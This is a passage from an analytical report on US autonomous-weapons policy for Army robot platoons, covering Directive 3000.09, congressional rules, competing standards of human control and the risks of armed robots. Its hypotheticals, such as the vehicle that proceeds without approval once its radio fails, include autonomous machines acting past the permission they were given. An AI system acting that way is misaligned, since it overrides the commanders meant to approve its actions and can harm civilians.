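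If the same robot offers all four settings, the Army needs senior review for the whole weapon, because the directive expressly includes weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Removing the area setting probably restores the exemption, but the directive is not explicit about this. The first exemption covers only weapons with no autonomous mode, so the Army would have to combine it with the third. The directive created a working group that can advise on such cases, and the Army would be sensible to consult it. Commanders in the field may not switch on an unapproved mode by themselves.

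The example also assumes that the radio works. An earlier version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed not to select new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version dropped that rule. A robot designed to start choosing targets when its link fails would still need senior review for use in an attack, because it would have an autonomous mode, but officials could now approve it. The old rule excluded that design for a semi-autonomous weapon. The old version also did not exempt the defense of unmanned vehicles from senior review, and it barred supervised weapons from selecting humans as targets in the defensive uses that it did exempt.

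Horowitz's description of the revision as "not a major policy change" slightly understates these changes, at least for a robot platoon. The introduction to an annotated edition by Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the new text the first major update since 2012. Breaking Defense emphasised the revision's extra guidance, including a flowchart and a working group, and found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

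### Little public evidence of reviews

Pentagon officials have said in the past that no weapon had gone through the senior review, and no later official statement seems to have confirmed or corrected this. Such decisions still seemed to lie ahead when Bajak (2023) wrote about the Pentagon's drone programme in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

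Tan argues that the directive naturally reads as meaning that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That goes further than the text, which permits such a weapon once the right officials have approved it. He has better support for adding that no reports contradict his view and that the Pentagon has not directly stated it.

The policy could be in use even if the public record showed no reviews. Humans have selected the targets for most armed robots so far, so those robots would be exempt, and experiments do not count as fielding. The reviews could also be secret. Congress should know more than the public, because a law for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report to its defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

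### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Three months after the deadline, the 2023 version is still the latest one known to the public.

The memorandum orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not specify which rules should change. Someone could cite this order to argue for a shorter senior review or more exemptions. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. That requirement would support keeping a soldier able to stop the robot in the area setting. Senator Ruben Gallego worried that the Pentagon would rewrite the policy too quickly, but so far it has been slow.

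Tan would keep the directive's basic classes but explain more clearly what counts as a "specific target group." In his example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if that goes wrong. These questions would be even harder for a robot platoon, because once four riflemen run into a village, telling them apart from the other people there is harder than identifying tanks.

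Tan's other example is weaker. The directive's glossary already excludes general classes outright, but he suggests the directive only implies that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" is too broad a group for a semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon therefore needs to clarify what happens when a real group splits up, more than how broad a class may be. Tan also wants the new text to cover AI systems that plan operations and propose actions to commanders.

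CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls for a much larger change: counting the software that assigns targets as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select and engage targets without a human. The change would matter if a company headquarters ran one program that distributed targets among a dozen robots.

The directive's current text may handle this problem better than Bondar and Mande suggest. It defines an operator as a person, so a gun that fires at targets chosen by a program, with no soldier selecting them, can hardly count as semi-autonomous. But the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and a developer might put targeting software in that category. Bondar and Mande's definition would close that gap. It would also send more software to senior review, which conflicts somewhat with their view that the United States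 should move faster.

### Congress and the waiver

Congress has so far focused on making the Pentagon report what it does. A law for fiscal 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2026 law also requires notice to Congress of any waiver. If the deputy secretary waived senior review for an armed robot in an emergency, the Pentagon would have to tell Congress, but Congress would have no vote on the decision.

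In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would write the directive's review process and standard of human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill had apparently not passed by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add safeguards to it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

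The committee's draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, provide ways to stop an attack and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the weapons, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objected that the draft doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. The draft is much less clear about what the soldier must do than about which features the machine must have.

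The draft would leave the example robot's area setting legal as long as a soldier could supervise the robot and take manual control. A robot sent beyond radio range to choose its own targets would have trouble meeting those conditions, though senior officials could approve it under the 2023 directive.

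## The dispute over human control and the risks

Few critics seem to have written directly about the Army's robot platoons. Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* comes closest by asking whether the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which the Army has since dropped, could tell enemy fighters from bystanders in a crowded city battle. The question is hard to answer for a vehicle that picks its own targets. If a soldier fires the gun by video, the answer depends on how much the soldier can see on the screen.

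Most other criticism concerns autonomous weapons in general. *Military and killer robots*, a Stop Killer Robots campaign page, objects that such weapons lack the judgment to tell civilians from combatants or to weigh whether an attack would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a robot with a human gunner. How far it applies to the Army therefore depends on whether its armed robots stay under remote control once there are many of them and the enemy is jamming the radios.

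### Meaningful human control and human judgment

Many campaigners and scholars want weapons to stay under *meaningful human control*. The phrase entered the diplomatic debate in 2014 through a briefing paper by the campaign group Article 36, and states have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the idea, but they give a useful summary of the conditions that most definitions share:

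- The operator has the training and information to make sound decisions about the weapon and its surroundings.
- The operator can change or stop what the weapon is doing, and has enough time to understand the situation first.
- Good design and extensive testing make the weapon predictable and reliable.
- People remain accountable for the weapon throughout its life, from design to disposal.

Organisations disagree about whether a human must be able to stop the weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four organisations' definitions of human control. Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the International Committee of the Red Cross all require that a human be able to intervene. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires only informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing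 and training. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who both worked on Directive 3000.09, wrote the Center's definition.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is close to theirs. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand and then release the weapon, whereas the other three definitions require control to continue into the attack. A robot that hunts for targets beyond radio range would not meet those three definitions, but senior officials could approve it under the directive.

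American diplomats have consistently refused to adopt "control" as the standard. According to DiNapoli, a US working paper from 2018 repeatedly uses the phrase "manual control", as if control meant operating a weapon by hand. The Army's own scientists are less wary of the term. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, use "meaningful human control" throughout a paper on future command systems, and agree that someone who presses a button without understanding why is not exercising it.

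The UN's expert group now uses the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In November 2026, governments at the UN decided to draft international rules on autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, disagreement over how to define the weapons had helped delay the talks for more than a decade.

### Why remote control may not last

In Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023), Rainey said the aim was to "offload risk" from soldiers. A remotely controlled robot could do that by meeting the enemy first, even if a human gunner chose every target and fired every shot.

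*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) gives three reasons why armies want more autonomy anyway: radio links fail or the enemy jams them, some events move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be too many robots for the available operators.

Jamming is the most obvious problem for a robot platoon, which had trouble in exercises keeping its links working even through interference from its own radios. If a robot holds its fire whenever the link drops, an enemy with a good jammer can stop the platoon's guns from firing just as the riflemen attack. Tan's article in Just Security describes one answer, the V2U, a flying munition that Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control.

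Ukraine used a less drastic solution in its drone raid on Russian airfields that June. Human operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal. An armed robot could work the same way, with people still selecting the targets. But four riflemen who have moved to another trench are harder to find again than aircraft on an airfield.

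Delay matters less than jamming in an attack on dug-in infantry, because people move slowly compared with incoming missiles. But if the video arrives a second late, an operator could still fire on a man who has just dropped his rifle. The case for machine speed is much stronger against attack drones, and the directive already exempts some such defences from senior review.

The number of robots may prove the hardest problem, because the Army wants the ratio to rise. Dooley and Miles (2025), in *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration*, describe the goal as one soldier controlling many robotic platforms. Suppose that each robot raises two alerts a minute, and that a soldier needs ten seconds to look at an alert and decide. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

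| Robots per soldier | Alerts a minute | Attention needed each minute | Time available per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | 80 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| 12 | 24 | 240 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

With four robots, the number Rasch wanted, the soldier falls 20 seconds further behind every minute. With Coffman's twelve, nobody could call the result a decision. Even two robots are harder to manage than the table suggests. The soldier is busy two-thirds of the time, and if the alerts arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ten seconds before the soldier looks at one. (The formula multiplies the busy share of the soldier's time by the ten seconds per alert, then divides by twice the idle share.) In a firefight the alerts would come in bunches, making the waits longer.

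The simplest remedy is more gunners, but the Army wants fewer soldiers per robot. Software could also merge or discard alerts. Cutting them from eight a minute to four would bring the load back to 40 seconds, but the software would then determine which alerts the soldier sees.

The robots could also hold their fire until the gunner is free. A cheap robot that waits may get destroyed, and the Army can afford that, but it can't accept the loss of the riflemen behind the robot in the same way. Brig. Gen. Chad Chalfont, who commanded the Army's armour school, told Lacdan that these formations could take on the suppression of the enemy, meaning fire that keeps the defenders' heads down. That fire doesn't protect the riflemen if the robots pause for long while they wait for the gunner.

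Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and reserving live control for last-minute changes. People have more time to think beforehand but know less about what they will find. A captain who decides the night before that robots may fire on the machine-gun positions across the river cannot know that villagers will take shelter in one of the trenches at dawn.

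The Army could accept a lower ratio, so none of this makes autonomy in engagement inevitable. But the pressure towards it is real, and some supporters of such teams expect it. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide from a British and an American policy institute, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) insist that teaming is different from full autonomy, but add that it can be a stepping stone towards more autonomy.

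### Control, intent or command

Maj. Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control as its standard for all AI in targeting. He considers control generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" what the system does. He would also stop describing control in terms of loops, since an inattentive operator is still "in the loop". He does not discuss the robot platoons, and he uses "human-machine integration" to mean a person taking part in a system's operation, not the Army's programme.

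According to DiNapoli, people can exercise that control by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it, and less of one requires more of another. He argues that the United States already works this way. It told the UN in 2024 that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and he suggests that only control could ensure this. If Washington accepted the word "control", it could help decide what the word means. He also wants the standard to cover software that proposes targets. In 2020 the Army tested one program that generated target coordinates and another that matched targets with weapons. The directive doesn't govern either program because neither is a weapon.

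His point about targeting software is persuasive, but his definition may be too generous. He compares supervision to microwaving popcorn, where nobody controls each kernel but anyone can stop the oven when the popcorn starts to burn. That works for a swarm of drones drifting away from its task, but a supervisor who stops a robot after it wrongly shoots someone is too late to help that person. He also relies on the Army's C-RAM gun, which can shoot down rockets and mortar rounds automatically, as a case where the programmers' judgment provides the control, but a mortar round in flight is much easier to recognise than a civilian.

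Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the National Defense University, want humans to make their choices earlier. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they point out that by the time a human is asked to approve a strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving only a few options. They would build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as weights. These would preserve slow-changing things like policy limits and strengthen or dampen quick reactions to events. For the river crossing, a captain might set a strong weight against firing anywhere near the village.

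The diagnosis is good, and the soldier who gets eight alerts a minute illustrates the problem. The remedy is still undeveloped, because nobody has shown how to turn "don't endanger the villagers" into a weight that works reliably in battle. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) had earlier demanded "immediate human evaluation and approval" for selecting and engaging targets. They admitted that this would slow decisions, but thought the extra time would improve judgment. Their Breaking Defense article calls human approval of lethal force an answer "as obvious as it is wrong", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier demand.

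Others would replace "control" with "command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) borrows from medicine, where patients can write down what doctors should do if they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would first work with a weapon in training and simulation, slowed to human speed where necessary, and then sign a similar document, an "advance control directive", setting out what the weapon may do. The proposal is partly meant to address the problem of one person being responsible for many machines at once. Devitt leaves open whether the machines' behaviour can be predictable enough.

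Hepworth and colleagues start instead from mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a purpose and limits and leaving the method to them. They argue that constant control wastes the advantages of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. In their example, a robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, with orders to ask the commander before any change of route that would add more than five percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds seven percent. The vehicle's request for permission does not get through, so it goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

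That is sensible for an ambulance, but an armed robot that did the same would exceed its permission to fire because its radio had failed. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command among people, does not apply to machines. "Command" may therefore suit the supply and rescue robots that the Army is buying now better than it suits the armed ones.

A final position is that no new standard is needed, because the law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, the Pentagon tests its weapons and has lawyers review them, and commanders answer for their orders. In current practice, as Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates repeat the mission back to their commander, then explain in detail how they will carry it out, and lawyers check the rules of engagement. They call the resulting control "acceptable, albeit not absolute".

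This defence is stronger than campaigners tend to acknowledge, because commanders have never had absolute control over human soldiers either. But it relies on subordinates who can explain themselves. A lieutenant who has misunderstood the plan will often reveal it in the briefing, whereas a robot might repeat the order perfectly and then mistake a shovel for a rifle. Only testing would reveal that flaw, so the strength of the defence depends on the quality of the tests, and the Army has published very few results for the robot platoons.

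### The risks and the replies

On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump ordered the directive's revision, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about what a hurried rewrite might do. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and stop enemies from manipulating the weapons, and he wanted answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He was writing about autonomous weapons and targeting software generally, but his concerns all apply to a platoon with armed robots.

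The gravest risk is that a robot shoots civilians or soldiers who are trying to surrender. The Army concept may reduce this risk as long as humans do the shooting. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell an American colonel's account of Taliban fighters firing from the roof of an apartment building that might have had families inside. His soldiers could shell it, fight their way in, or withdraw. With a robot, they could enter without risking soldiers' lives, and a gunner who is in no danger can wait before firing. But the concept also calls for robots to suppress the enemy with fire, and anyone who wants to surrender would have to stand up under that fire. It is also unclear how anyone would surrender to a robot with no soldier nearby.

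DiNapoli doubts the usual objection to letting software pick targets, which is that it will make more mistakes than people do. He expects that machines may sometimes apply the rules better than tired humans. He worries more about a machine that obeys the law and nothing more. In his example, an autonomous drone strikes a group of fighters on a fairly quiet street and lawfully kills some bystanders, when one block later there would have been none. A human might have waited. A programmer could tell the drone to wait too, so the example is weaker than he thinks, but somebody has to foresee the case. The Red Cross, Devitt notes, would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would avoid the problem but still let a robot shoot down drones by itself.

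Friendly fire is a particular danger for these platoons because the riflemen attack last, through the area where the robots have been shooting. The usual reply is that people also kill their own side. At Nasiriyah in 2003, an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit after communications had broken down, one of several human failures that Madison and colleagues describe. A robot that receives every soldier's position by radio could hold its fire near them, but this protection would be weakest when the enemy is jamming.

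An enemy may also try to fool the robots. Gallego warns that an adversary could provoke a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, so that the host country closes its bases or airspace to American forces. The directive already requires training and testing against interference. Remote control isn't a complete answer either, because an enemy can attack the control link. A more autonomous robot needs the link less, but an enemy has more to gain from deceiving its sensors.

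Of the risks, the sides disagree most about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use. DiNapoli tries to show how blame would follow that chain. In his example, a commander sends a drone after a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men there wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly at fault. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell the colours apart and nobody told the commander, the trainers may be at fault. He concedes that investigators would need good records to establish any of this.

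In practice, the blame may fall on the people closest to the accident. When the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made the crew's errors more likely. In the robot platoon, a gunner who approved a bad target in the 7.5 seconds available could be blamed in the same way. A court could hold someone responsible, but probably not the person who decided on four robots per soldier.

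The last risk is that leaders will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers will die. The Strategy Bridge's *Strategy, Ethics, and Trust Issues* treats this as a strategic problem, but for Kaushal and colleagues, making war politically easier for the United States and Britain is one of the aims. They argue that this should deter enemies from starting a war, and that limited wars might end in negotiation once one side has lost most of its machines. Both are possible, but there is little evidence for either. A human gunner for every robot would not remove this risk, because it comes from the Army concept itself. Kaushal and colleagues also warn that an enemy who cannot reach the operators on the battlefield may attack them where they sleep, as Iraq did when it fired a missile at an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991.
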